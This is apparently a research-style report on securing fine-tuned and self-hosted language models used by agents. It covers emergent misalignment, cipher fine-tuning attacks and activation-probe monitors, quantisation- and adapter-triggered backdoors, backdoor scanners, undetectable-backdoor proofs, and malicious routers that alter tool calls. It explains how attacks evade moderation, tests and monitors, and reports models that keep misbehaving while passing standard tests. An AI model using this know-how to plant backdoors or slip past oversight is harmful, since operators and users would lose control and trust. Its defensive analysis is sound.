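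Reported rates of emergent misalignment are hard to compare because most studies ask a few questions and have another language model score each answer from 0 to 100. A different judge or cut-off can change the rate substantially, even for identical answers, and a low score may reflect lost ability instead of misalignment. Domingues and colleagues built a test with 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, including deception, dangerous content and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They excluded test items from the training domain, compared each model with its original version, and trained matched controls on harmless answers to the same prompts. Across eight open-weight models and 13 datasets, models with nearly the same overall rate could misbehave in very different ways.

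In Wang and colleagues' work, models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on wrong advice recommended directly harmful things. The models trained on insecure code seem more worrying in an agent with shell access. However, most of this evidence concerns written answers, and Betley and colleagues caution that their tests may not predict practical harm.

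Further training on a small number of good examples reduces emergent misalignment, and so does suppressing the associated activations during fine-tuning. Stopping the training early does not seem adequate. Domingues and colleagues note that current remedies reduce the effect without eliminating it, and that some only hide it, so the model passes standard tests but still misbehaves in certain contexts.

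### What a hosted fine-tuning service can check

A provider that lets customers fine-tune a closed model takes on some of the risk of open weights, as Stanford HAI points out. But the provider still controls the machines, so it can check the customer's work at four points.

The service can screen the data before training starts. In its March 2025 documentation, Microsoft describes an automatic check for categories such as hate, violence and self-harm. If harmful content exceeds a set severity, the training job fails, and the customer receives a list of the categories and pays nothing for the job. Researchers have evaded data screening, sometimes with data that looks harmless. Emergent misalignment makes screening harder, because the training examples need not resemble the behaviour the provider wants to prevent.

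During training, the provider can mix in safety examples or limit how the weights change. Li and colleagues tested both ideas. Lisa, a method that alternates between the customer's task and safety training, reduced harmful outputs from 89% to 78.5% in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct when the training data included 200 harmful examples and 2,000 ordinary ones. SaLoRA keeps an adapter's changes away from parts of the model that matter for safety. After ordinary training with SaLoRA, the two models reported refused 99% of harmful requests. After training on data that was 5% harmful, they refused only 16% and 12%. Such methods may therefore keep an honest customer from weakening a model's safety training by accident, but they protect poorly against a determined attacker.

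After training, the service can test the model before allowing anyone to use it. Microsoft does this automatically, using its cloud platform's built-in risk and safety measures. OpenAI appears to do something similar, judging by a customer's post on its developer forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*. The customer had trained GPT-4.1 mini to plan data analyses, and the trained model failed OpenAI's safety tests. The customer then retrained with the same seed and settings on an older dataset that had previously produced a passing model, and the new model failed too. A reply said that OpenAI had issued an update to prevent a recurrence. One forum post is thin evidence about the whole service, but it illustrates how a customer may be unable to tell whether training has made the model less safe or the test has changed.

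Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning*, propose a more thorough review at this stage. They give an auditing agent the dataset and the model from before and after fine-tuning, and ask it for a risk score. With both versions, the agent can look for changes in behaviour that are invisible in the data. They tested the agent on eight strong attacks and found that it can detect harmful fine-tuning before deployment.

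Finally, the provider can run classifiers whenever someone uses the model. A conventional classifier reads the prompt, the answer or both. This can work well on plain text, but a fine-tuned model may be able to interpret requests that the classifier cannot.

### A monitor that reads the model's activations

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) tests a defence that avoids this problem by examining the fine-tuned model's activations. The model has to decode a disguised request to answer it, so the request's meaning should leave some trace in the activations even if the text looks innocent.

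The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Some learned harmless skills such as answering general questions or describing proteins, while others learned to answer harmful requests in various ciphers. The researchers then gave the copies test prompts and recorded the activations h at the last token in layer 32. From these they trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier that gives each prompt a probability of being harmful:

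p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u · h + b)))

Training sets the numbers u and b. The researchers trained one probe on activations from many fine-tuned copies so that it would learn signs of harm that remain after fine-tuning, rather than quirks of one copy. A provider could reject prompts that score above a threshold and send those in a middle range for further review. The probe adds very little computation because the model computes the activations anyway.

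They compared the probe with the fine-tuned model judging its own input, a separate Claude model, and OpenAI's moderation service. The table gives the range of accuracy across the test sets.

| Monitor | Copies trained on harmless skills | Copies trained on ciphers |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | 99.6–100% | 96.8–100% |
| Fine-tuned model judging itself | 86.0–99.9% | 87.4–99.9% |
| Separate Claude model | 83.0–99.7% | 45.8–100% |
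| OpenAI's moderation service | 65.9–99.8% | 0–0.2% |

The probe was 96.8%, 99.3% and 99.5% accurate on the three of the seven ciphers it had not seen in training. A probe trained only on plain text did much worse, but adding a single family of ciphers to the training data improved it greatly. The two language-model monitors' failures occurred even though they had instructions to watch for ciphers and examples to guide them.

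The researchers removed the direction that the probe had found and trained a new probe on what remained. They could repeat this about 100 times with almost no loss of accuracy. The model's recognition of harm therefore seems to be spread across many directions, whereas a single direction controls refusals. This suggests that fine-tuning can leave a model able to recognise a harmful request but no longer inclined to refuse it, which would explain why the probe works on compromised models.

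However, the researchers did not test attackers who know about the probe and train their model to evade it. The probe looks for harmful prompts, so it would probably miss emergent misalignment, in which a model gives harmful answers to innocent prompts. False alarms would be a particular nuisance for agents, because even a low rate per call adds up over a job with hundreds of calls.

A provider or a self-hosting operator could run such a probe, but a customer of a managed API could not, because it does not receive the activations.

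### OpenAI closes self-serve fine-tuning

OpenAI is withdrawing its self-serve fine-tuning service in three steps.

| Date | Who can no longer start a fine-tuning job |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that had never used fine-tuning |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days |
| 6 January 2027 | The remaining active customers |

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* confirms that existing fine-tuned models will work only until their base models shut down. Customers who fine-tuned GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 therefore gain little extra time, because both base models shut down on 14 January 2027. A customer who discovers on 7 January that its agent no longer refuses harmful requests cannot train a replacement through the service, and the agent will stop working a week later anyway.

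Any of these customers who move to another host should ask which of the four checks it performs and whether it will disclose the results, since a model that passed one company's safety tests has not necessarily passed another's. Those who move to open weights will have to do all the checks themselves.

### Open weights and tamper-resistant training

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune them in private, and the developer cannot run any of the four checks. A hosting company that fine-tunes open models for its customers could run such checks, but a customer who fails them can fine-tune the same weights elsewhere.

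The developer therefore has to build any protection into the weights before release. Tamper-resistant training is meant to do this, for example by simulating an attacker's fine-tuning during safety training and rewarding the model for staying safe afterwards. Researchers have proposed dozens of such defences. Hossain and colleagues note that these researchers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but that independent testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at most.

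Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, five of which had added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. These included harmless and harmful fine-tuning and direct changes to a model's activations. They measured harm with StrongREJECT, which scores from 0 to 1 how fully and convincingly a response complies with a harmful request. They discarded any attack that reduced the model's score on a general knowledge and reasoning test by more than a tenth, since a broken model is little use to an attacker.

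At least one attack succeeded against every model, with a score above 0.74. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 0.88 without added defences and 0.87 with a defence called CRL. Another defence, TAR, reduced the worst score by 0.12, but it also reduced accuracy on the general test from 45% to about 18%. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, and some came from not following the required answer format. Few operators would accept such a loss in an agent. In preliminary tests, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to tamper with as the smaller ones.

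The defences did better against mild tampering. In one test, Hossain and colleagues limited the attacker to 64 training steps and data that was 2% harmful. Booster, a defence they tuned for these conditions, reduced the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 in Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 in the Llama-3-8B base model. CRL also reduced the average harm score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. Tamper-resistant training may therefore do more to help operators avoid accidents than to help developers stop attackers.

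All these defences try to make a model keep refusing. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) points out that they leave the harmful knowledge from pretraining in the model. Developers could instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, an approach Hossain and colleagues did not test. This might help with weapons or dangerous chemistry, but it would do little for a coding agent, whose job requires the same knowledge as deleting files or uploading a password.

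### Defences that work at only one stage

Li and colleagues found that defences rarely carry over between stages of fine-tuning. They based this on five experiments that paired backdoor attacks with defences designed for a different stage. Three methods for hardening a model before fine-tuning had almost no effect on a backdoor that an attacker added later through the model's token embeddings, the numbers that represent each token. The backdoor still worked at least 98% of the time in every test.

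Repairing a model afterwards sometimes made it worse. One method, which removes weights that seem associated with harmful behaviour, reduced a backdoor's attack success rate from 84% to 44% in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. In the corresponding base model, which had no safety training, the method raised that rate from 64% to 98%, and raised compliance with harmful requests that lacked the trigger from 4% to 88%. A backdoor detector that had performed almost perfectly in its original paper did no better than chance on four of the five models.

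Some attacks also failed to carry over. Editing a few weights directly planted backdoors almost perfectly in an older model, GPT-2, but succeeded at most 40% of the time in the newer models and hardly at all in half the tests. Backdoors planted in one language never worked in another, although earlier research on larger models had found success rates above 90%. Li and colleagues suspect that their models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, were not multilingual enough, so this result may not apply to the models behind most agents.

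A defence that worked in a paper may therefore fail on an operator's own model, and a model hardened before fine-tuning may no longer be safe after someone adds an adapter. The operator should rerun its safety tests on the exact combination of weights and adapters that the agent will use.

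## Tampered model files, adapters and serving software

Before an operator can run a model, someone has to package it, publish it and load it onto a server. The files usually come from a public repository such as Hugging Face, often after a volunteer has compressed them. Each step can introduce a fault that the developer's original model did not have. Customers of a managed API never handle the files, so they depend on the provider to get these steps right and can do little to check.

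### Files that run code when loaded

A model consists of weights and the code that turns them into outputs, and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out that attackers can tamper with either. Malicious code, the more familiar problem, can take over the machine as soon as the operator loads the model, before the agent sends a prompt.

The risk depends partly on the file format. Many older models come as pickle files, which use Python's standard method of saving objects. Python loads a pickle file by carrying out the instructions in it, and an instruction can call almost any function on the machine, including one that runs a shell command. An attacker can add such a call without changing the weights, so the model still works normally. Files in the newer safetensors format contain no instructions. They have a header listing each block of weights by name,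 number type, shape and position, followed by the weights, which the software only has to copy into memory.

A repository with safetensors weights can still contain malicious code, because models with an unusual design often come with their own Python files. vLLM is supposed to run these files only if the operator turns on the trust_remote_code setting, but several flaws have undermined this protection. One flaw, described in the OSV vulnerability database entry *PYSEC-2026-2015* (2026), let an attacker with two repositories run commands on the host when a user loaded the model from one of them. According to the Nixpkgs Security Tracker, vLLM versions from 0.10.1 until the fix in 0.14.0 also ran a repository's code at server startup without checking the setting.

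Two further flaws remained after that fix, so an operator who upgraded to 0.14.0 in January 2026 still had both. Before version 0.18.0, two of vLLM's own files always turned the setting on for parts of certain models, even if the operator had explicitly turned it off, according to *CVE-2026-27893* in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Before version 0.22.0, attackers could run code on a server by publishing a malicious model on Hugging Face, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026). The security check was an assert statement, which Python skips in optimised mode. Given this history, it makes sense to open unfamiliar models on a machine that holds no credentials and cannot reach the company network.

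### Altered weights and adapters

Anyone can download an open-weight model, alter it and publish the result under a similar name. The backdoored coding models in *Kerkoporta* could be distributed this way. An attacker may not need to train the model, since *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) edits weights directly to plant backdoors in models that read images.

A malicious adapter can get past an operator who has checked the base model carefully. LoRA leaves the base model's weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

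W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. Adapters are therefore easy to share separately from the base model, and people publish them for tasks such as moderating content or choosing tools. Li and colleagues note in their fine-tuning survey that an attacker can publish a backdoored adapter and wait for others to download and merge it. The base model's checksum still matches because nobody has changed its file.

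### How rounding can turn a harmless model into a harmful one

Quantisation stores weights with fewer bits, often 4 instead of 16, so that a model fits on cheaper hardware. In a simple version, the software picks a step size s for a group of weights and rounds each weight w to the nearest multiple:

Q(w) = s × round(w / s)

If quantisation rounds weights to the nearest 0.1, weights of 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. Many different full-precision models therefore round to the same quantised model. Each rounding error is small, but across billions of weights the errors can together change the model's behaviour. An attacker can exploit this by publishing a full-precision model that behaves well in tests but behaves badly once someone quantises it.

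Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Mind the Gap* with GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp and Ollama, two popular programs for running models locally. GGUF's most common quantisation methods adjust the step size to fit each block of weights, which makes the rounding harder to predict, but the attack still worked. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B wrote code in which a scanner found no vulnerability, along with its score on a general knowledge test. The researchers attacked one GGUF format at a time.

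| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Code with no vulnerability found | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Original, full precision | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Attacked, full precision | 99.7–100% | 65.6–65.7% |
| Attacked, 3- to 6-bit formats | 13.5–20.0% | 62.4–65.5% |
| Attacked, 2-bit format | 19.9% | 53.0% |

An operator comparing the full-precision files would probably prefer the attacked model, because it wrote safer code than the original. Volunteers often quantise models and upload the results, so an honest volunteer could unknowingly publish the harmful version. The attack could also weaken refusals. In the researchers' tests, four small chat models gave harmful answers 0% to 15% of the time at full precision and 75% to 94% of the time at 4 bits.

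An adapter can do the same to a genuine base model. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, trained adapters to respond to the rounding errors that quantisation leaves in the base model's weights. One adapter helped Qwen3-4B choose which function to call. On requests that should have gone to one particular function, the model never chose the attacker's alternative at full precision, but it did so 88.0% to 97.6% of the time in five 4-bit formats. The result was still a valid tool call, and the prompt contained no unusual trigger string for a filter to catch.

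The attacker did not need to know exactly how the victim would quantise the model. The function-calling attack succeeded between 32.8% and 96.0% of the time with nine other configurations of three of the same quantisation methods. At 8 bits, where rounding errors are smaller, it succeeded about 12% of the time.

*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar danger for a model built for military or analytical work, which passes its security tests before users quantise it for small devices. The remedy is to test the model at the precision at which it will run. Li, Zhu and colleagues propose running the same prompts before and after quantisation and sorting them into groups, for example by the function that should handle them. For each group, the operator calculates

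H = (prompts answered correctly before quantisation but wrongly after it) / (all prompts in the group)

and rejects the combination if any group exceeds a set limit. The grouping matters because an attack may affect only one function. Suppose an agent uses 50 functions equally often and an adapter hijacks one of them 95% of the time. The overall error rate rises by only 1.9 percentage points, but H for that function is 95%. The operator has to repeat the test whenever the quantisation settings change.

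Operators may also be able to repair the model. Egashira and colleagues found that adding random noise to the weights before rounding could restore the original level of code security. However, the right amount of noise differed tenfold between two models, and too much made a model worse at ordinary tasks. *ReQOR* (2026) uses the full-precision model as a reference for repairing the quantised one, but an operator who downloaded only the quantised file does not have that reference.

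Quantisation does not reliably remove an ordinary backdoor either. In *TrojanMaxxing*, one backdoor in PaliGemma, a model that reads images, still worked 96% of the time after quantisation to 4 bits but stopped working at 8 bits. In other cases, quantisation removed the backdoor but left the model useless.

### Quantised files that fail by accident

A quantised copy can also be faulty without an attacker. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, tested 305 files in Ollama's official library, covering every eligible version from 15 families of models that can write code. The study first tested each file on 15 easy programming tasks, then ran a full benchmark of 164 tasks on those that did very badly when a higher-precision version of the same model did well. Seven of the 305 files (2.3%) solved at most six of the 164 tasks. All seven were 2- or 3-bit versions of models with no more than 4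 billion parameters.

Patodiya rebuilt the files behind five of the failures from the developers' original weights, and every block of weights matched. The files were exactly what the quantisation software should have produced, but the settings were poor. An earlier version of the study had blamed these five failures on defective conversions.

The missing step was calibration, which uses sample text to estimate which rounding errors matter most. Adding it raised Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's score from zero to between 76 and 113 tasks at three of the four failing levels. The same uncalibrated settings worked for the 1.5-billion-parameter version, so an operator cannot predict a failure from the settings alone.

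The broken models answered at normal speed, and some of their answers looked plausible at first. When asked for a one-line function, one model wrote a fluent introduction, the function's name and a description of what it did, but no working code. Packaging can cause similar problems. Two files from a community uploader lacked the chat template that marks where each message begins and ends. With the correct template, one file's score rose from 16 to 98 out of 164, and the other's rose from 18 to 101.

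A partly damaged model that usually works but occasionally writes the wrong path in a command is more dangerous than one that fails every task, because it is harder to notice. Patodiya's short test would often miss such a model. None of the 66 files Patodiya sampled from those that passed was non-functional, but one file that passed solved only 10 of 49 further tasks, while a 4-bit version of the same model solved 28. The test took about 30 seconds per file, so an operator can easily run it and then add tests with the agent's own tools.

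### Flaws in the inference server

An inference server processes both model files and users' requests, and either can contain an attack. An intruder who takes over the server can read every prompt and change tool calls after the model produces them, even if the model itself has not been tampered with.

GCVE's *GHSA-4R2X-XPJR-7CVV* (2026), a February advisory, describes how a link to a malicious video could run commands on a vLLM server. One bug revealed memory addresses in an error message, and another, in a library that decodes images, let the attacker overwrite memory. The default installation required no login, and turning on API keys did not prevent the attack because one route processed the video before checking the key. According to GitLab's copy of the advisory, the flaw affected only servers running a video model on vLLM versions before 0.14.1. An agent that sends video links from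 web pages to such a server could deliver the attack without anyone noticing.

Ordinary requests can also be dangerous in the way pickle files are. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2018* describes how vLLM unsafely rebuilt objects from data that users sent through its API. Any user of that API could crash the server and might be able to run code on it. Version 0.11.1 fixed the problem.

Ollama's recent flaws mostly involve GGUF files. A file that contains only data can still do harm if the program reading it does not check the sizes written inside. *CVE-2026-65315* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, reports that a file smaller than one kilobyte could crash an Ollama server by declaring enormous sizes, because the server tried to reserve that much memory. CERT/CC's *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026) reported in April that when the server quantised a crafted file, it copied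 parts of its own memory into the new model.

The most widely reported case, "Bleeding Llama", also leaked memory through a crafted file. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482* says that the leak could include API keys and users' conversations, and that Ollama required no login for the two functions involved. Version 0.17.1 fixed the flaw. The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) reported that it probably affected over 300,000 servers, but two measurement studies that Patodiya cites each found a little over 150,000 Ollama servers or addresses exposed to the internet. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, so the operators most at risk are those who have opened it to a network without adding a login.

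### Hashes, signatures and model signing

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, the most common kind, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and changing even one weight gives a completely different result. If the operator's hash of a downloaded file matches the published one, the download is almost certainly identical to the file the publisher hashed. But a hash on the same web page as the file protects mainly against a damaged download, since an attacker who can replace the file can probably replace the hash too.

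A digital signature solves this with a pair of keys. The publisher keeps the private key secret and gives everyone the public key. Model signing applies this method to a whole collection of files:

1. The publisher hashes every file, including the weights, the configuration, the chat template and any code.
2. The publisher lists the file names and hashes in a document called a manifest and signs it with the private key.
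3. The operator gets the public key from a source it trusts, separate from the download, and uses it to check the signature on the manifest.
4. The operator hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest.
5. The server loads the files only if every hash matches, ideally straight after the check so that nobody can swap a file in between.

A valid signature shows only that the holder of the private key approved these exact files. The publisher may still be dishonest, the key may have leaked, or a newer version may exist. A signature also doesn't show what the model learned, so a developer could unknowingly sign weights that an outsider had backdoored through the pretraining data. Even an unaltered file that is exactly what its publisher intended may not work, as the broken Ollama files show.

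Quantising a model changes the file, so the developer's signature no longer applies. A self-hosting operator can verify the signed original, quantise it on its own machines and sign the result. The operator can also rebuild someone else's quantised copy and compare the weights, as Patodiya did. Comparing whole-file hashes can miss a match, because files with identical weights can have different names or licences in their metadata. Three uploads under other names contained the same weights as one broken file, but one of the three had a different hash. Adapters need their own signatures, and even two validly signed files may behave badly together.

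### Scanning finished weights for backdoors

Since signatures cannot reveal a backdoor, researchers have tried to find backdoors in the model's weights. Microsoft's scanner, developed by Bullwinkel and colleagues, starts by extracting text the model has memorised and collecting the strings that recur most often.

The next step is to test fragments of these strings for three signs of a trigger. Each test involves placing a fragment before an ordinary prompt and observing the model's internal activity or output.

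Attention determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw heavily on each other, while the rest of the prompt draws little on them. The model seems to process the trigger almost separately.

A trigger also tends to make the output more predictable. Researchers measure unpredictability as entropy,

H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i)

where p(i) is the probability of each possible next token. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1 bit. If one of them has a probability of 99%, the entropy falls to about 0.08 bits. A backdoor that always produces the same sentence causes a large drop, while one that produces varied insecure code causes a smaller one.

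Finally, the trigger makes the model's normal answer to the prompt much less likely. The scanner combines the three measurements into a score and keeps the ten best candidates. It then adds each candidate to a set of test prompts and raises an alarm if the answers change enough. When the scanner tests for insecure code, the rate of vulnerabilities must at least double to raise the alarm.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had made themselves through supervised fine-tuning, and 13 clean ones.

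| Model | Planted behaviour | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270M | Repeats a fixed sentence | 5 of 6 |
| Distill-Qwen, 1.5B | Repeats a fixed sentence | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | Repeats a fixed sentence | 12 of 12 |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | Repeats a fixed sentence | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Repeats a fixed sentence | 3 of 3 |
| Two models from Hugging Face, 7B and 13B | Repeats a fixed sentence | 2 of 2 |
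| Phi-4-mini | Writes insecure code | 3 of 3 |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | Writes insecure code | 2 of 3 |
| Clean models | None | 0 of 13 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-sentence backdoors (88%) and five of the six backdoors that produced insecure code. For one of those five, the string it found did not resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is too small to establish a low false-alarm rate. The true rate could still be as high as about 21% at 95% confidence. Even a much lower rate would be a problem for a large repository. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, a scanner that catches 88% of backdoored models and flags 1% of clean ones would raise 88 correct alarms and 999 false ones among 100,000 models. False alarms matter less to an operator choosing between three models, who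 can reject any that the scanner flags.

The method also requires access to the weights and a trigger that is a fixed, memorised string. An attacker who knew about the scanner could try to evade it by training the model to respond only to the exact trigger. The scanner can search for candidate triggers without knowing the harmful behaviour, but its final comparison uses one test for fixed sentences and another for insecure code. Someone would have to design a new test for tool calls before it could detect a backdoored agent of the kind Boisvert and colleagues made. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one defence among several.

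Triggers defined by meaning are harder to find. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the trigger was a user's obsession with a fictional franchise. The researchers sampled 512 outputs without giving the model a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, and even that one would not have triggered it. This tested the scanner's premise but not the whole scanner. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried other methods of finding triggers defined by meaning, such as "the year is 2028", when the defender already knows the harmful behaviour. The methods worked on simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

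### Backdoors that are provably hard to detect

Better scanners may find many of the backdoors that current ones miss, but not all. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a malicious trainer can plant some backdoors that no efficient test can detect, provided that certain standard problems in cryptography are as hard as experts believe. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key, which lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly, for example in the last digits of the amount requested.

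In the formal version, honest training produces a classifier h that answers 1 or −1. The malicious trainer instead produces a classifier h′ and a key k. For any input x, the key makes it easy to find a very similar input x′ that reverses the answer:

x′ = Activate(x, k), with h′(x′) = −h′(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish h′ from h without the key. Goldwasser and colleagues proved undetectability separately for testers who can only submit inputs (black-box access) and for those who can also read the weights (white-box access).

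The black-box proof works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. The trainer adds a check that changes the answer if a valid signature is hidden in the small details of the input. Nobody can forge a signature without the key, so a tester cannot find even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ. The backdoor can survive further training, but a tester who can read the classifier's internals might notice the check.

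The white-box proof is stronger, because the backdoor stays hidden even from someone with the weights and the training data. The trainer uses the standard training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. But the proof covers only two simple kinds of model, those based on random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer.

The black-box result suggests that customers of a managed language model cannot rule out a deliberate backdoor by sending prompts, however many they send. The proof concerns classifiers, but a dishonest provider could put a similar signature check in the software around a language model. The theorem implies much less about open weights. Nobody has proved that a trainer can hide a backdoor this way in a large language model trained by the usual methods. The theorem also does not imply that typical backdoors are undetectable, and Microsoft's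 scanner found most of those it was tested on.

Kaneko (2026) shows in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who works only through labelled training examples cannot get this kind of protection. The attacker can plant a backdoor this way only if training teaches the model which inputs contain the trigger. A defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used could run the same training, and so could learn any rule the attacker is able to plant.

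Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger depended on the number at one secret position, the attacked models recognised it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. When the trigger depended on a secret calculation over all 16 numbers, neither set of models did better than chance on new inputs.

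This argument does not apply to an attacker who edits the weights directly. Kaneko cites work by Draguns and colleagues, who built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A malicious publisher of open weights could therefore do things that someone posting poisoned text on the web could not. Kaneko's result also assumes that the defender has examples of inputs that do and do not set off the backdoor. An operator may have such examples only if the agent has already misbehaved several times and the operator kept the prompts.

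## Routers and resellers between the agent and the model

Many agents send their prompts to a router, a service that passes requests to one or more model providers and returns the replies. Unless the agent can verify that a reply matches the model's output, the router's operator can replace a safe command with a dangerous one undetected, even if the model is sound and its server is well run.

Developers use routers to reach many providers with one key and one bill, and to switch to a second provider when the first fails. Some routers also sell access at lower prices, or in countries that the provider does not serve. OpenRouter, a large commercial service, offers more than 400 models from over 60 providers, according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026). Many companies instead run their own router with LiteLLM, an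 open-source program. Most agents work with either kind. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 23 of 25 popular agents and chat programs let users supply their own key or endpoint.

### Two encrypted connections

TLS, the encryption used for https web addresses, protects data between two endpoints. If the user's settings name the router as the agent's endpoint, the agent's encrypted connection ends there. The router decrypts the request, checks which model it specifies, and opens a second encrypted connection to the provider. The reply returns by the same route. An eavesdropper on either connection sees only encrypted data, but the router sees everything in plain text, including any source code and passwords the agent has read.

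Suppose the agent fixing auth.ts needs a well-known testing library, and the model outputs a command to install it. The router replaces the library's name with that of a similarly named package from an attacker and leaves the rest of the reply unchanged. The agent receives a valid tool call with the model's explanation and installs the attacker's package. The agent's log shows the altered command as the model's output. If an investigator later sends the same prompt directly to the provider, the model will probably return the safe command.

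Safety training cannot prevent a router from changing a model's answer, because the change happens after the model has answered. Ordinary software tests may not reveal the change either. Luo and colleagues built a router that weakened the security of code written by five recent models. The altered code passed the public tests for 62.4% of a set of programming problems, compared with 65.4% for unaltered code. Of the altered solutions that passed, 99.7% contained the weakness. Without added safeguards, four coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, blocked none of the 400 malicious changes that Fu and colleagues tried.

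### What 428 routers did

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested whether real routers do this. They bought access to 28 routers from shops on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They ran a coding agent through each router in a sandbox, executed every command it returned, and watched for unexpected network connections and file changes. They also planted monitored credentials in the traffic.

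| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Put malicious code into a tool call | 1 | 8 |
| Used a planted Amazon cloud key | 0 | 17 |
| Took money from a planted cryptocurrency wallet | 0 | 1 |

Fu and colleagues add the last two rows together and report 18 routers that abused credentials, which is right if no router did both.

About 2% of the routers tested injected malicious code, but this is not an estimate for routers in general. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a commentary on the full paper, most of the sampled routers came from Chinese-language markets and communities, and the study left out enterprise services. The study also tested only 28 paid routers. If paid routers abused credentials as often as the free ones did, a sample that size would still contain no abusers about 28% of the time, so finding none is weak evidence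 that paying for a router protects credentials.

The count of nine malicious routers is probably too low, because the researchers' tests would have missed any router that misbehaved only under conditions the tests didn't meet. Two of the free routers hid what they were doing. One behaved normally for the first 50 requests, and the other acted only when the agent was running commands without approval on certain kinds of software project. These conditions work much like a backdoor's trigger, but they are in the router's software instead of the model's weights.

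The dishonest party may also be several steps away from the developer. A developer might buy access from a reseller, who buys it from an aggregator, who sends the requests through OpenRouter. Each can read and change the traffic, but the agent's settings list only the reseller. Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured decoy routers, and other people's traffic soon began to flow through them. The decoys received 440 Codex sessions containing 99 credentials. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was running commands without asking for approval, so an attacker would only have needed to make a simple change to a command.

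### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

A company that runs its own router doesn't have to trust an outside operator, but it still depends on the router's software. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the main public source of Python packages. Fu and colleagues report that both versions collected credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. According to Trend Micro, 1.82.8 appeared 13 minutes after 1.82.7 and ran whenever any Python program started, even if the program didn't use LiteLLM.

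Accounts of the cause differ. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, following Liu and colleagues, attributes it to dependency confusion, in which an installer fetches an attacker's package instead of the intended one. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* attributes it to a stolen publishing token. The malicious code could have read and altered everything that passed through an affected router, but the reported harm was theft, so the case is not a confirmed example of altered commands.

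Bugs in router software can expose the same secrets. In August 2026, LiteLLM's developers fixed a flaw that let anyone with a valid login to a company's router make it send the company's provider keys to an outside address. A single leak can be expensive because a router holds the keys to every provider a company uses.

### Relays selling current models

A newer study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tested 20 routers that sell access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. It confirmed no malicious code or other injected content in 3,332 replies to harmless coding and setup requests.

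This is compatible with the earlier result. If 2.1% of routers injected code, as in Liu and colleagues' sample, a sample of 20 would contain none about 65% of the time. Wu and colleagues also mainly chose services with English websites that accept cards or PayPal, and sent short, separate requests. These requests would not have triggered a router that acts only during a long session or when a valuable credential appears.

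They did find less dramatic problems. Four services returned tool calls that the request had forbidden, but this did not recur in a second round of tests 11 to 18 days later. Five reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API for identical requests. For one question, the official API counted 36 tokens, while two services each reported 4,416. These services may have added thousands of tokens of hidden instructions or reported a false count. The researchers could check the account balance at only one of the five, and it had charged for the extra tokens. Hidden instructions would be more serious for an agent's operator because they could change what the agent does.

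### Resellers that may serve a different model

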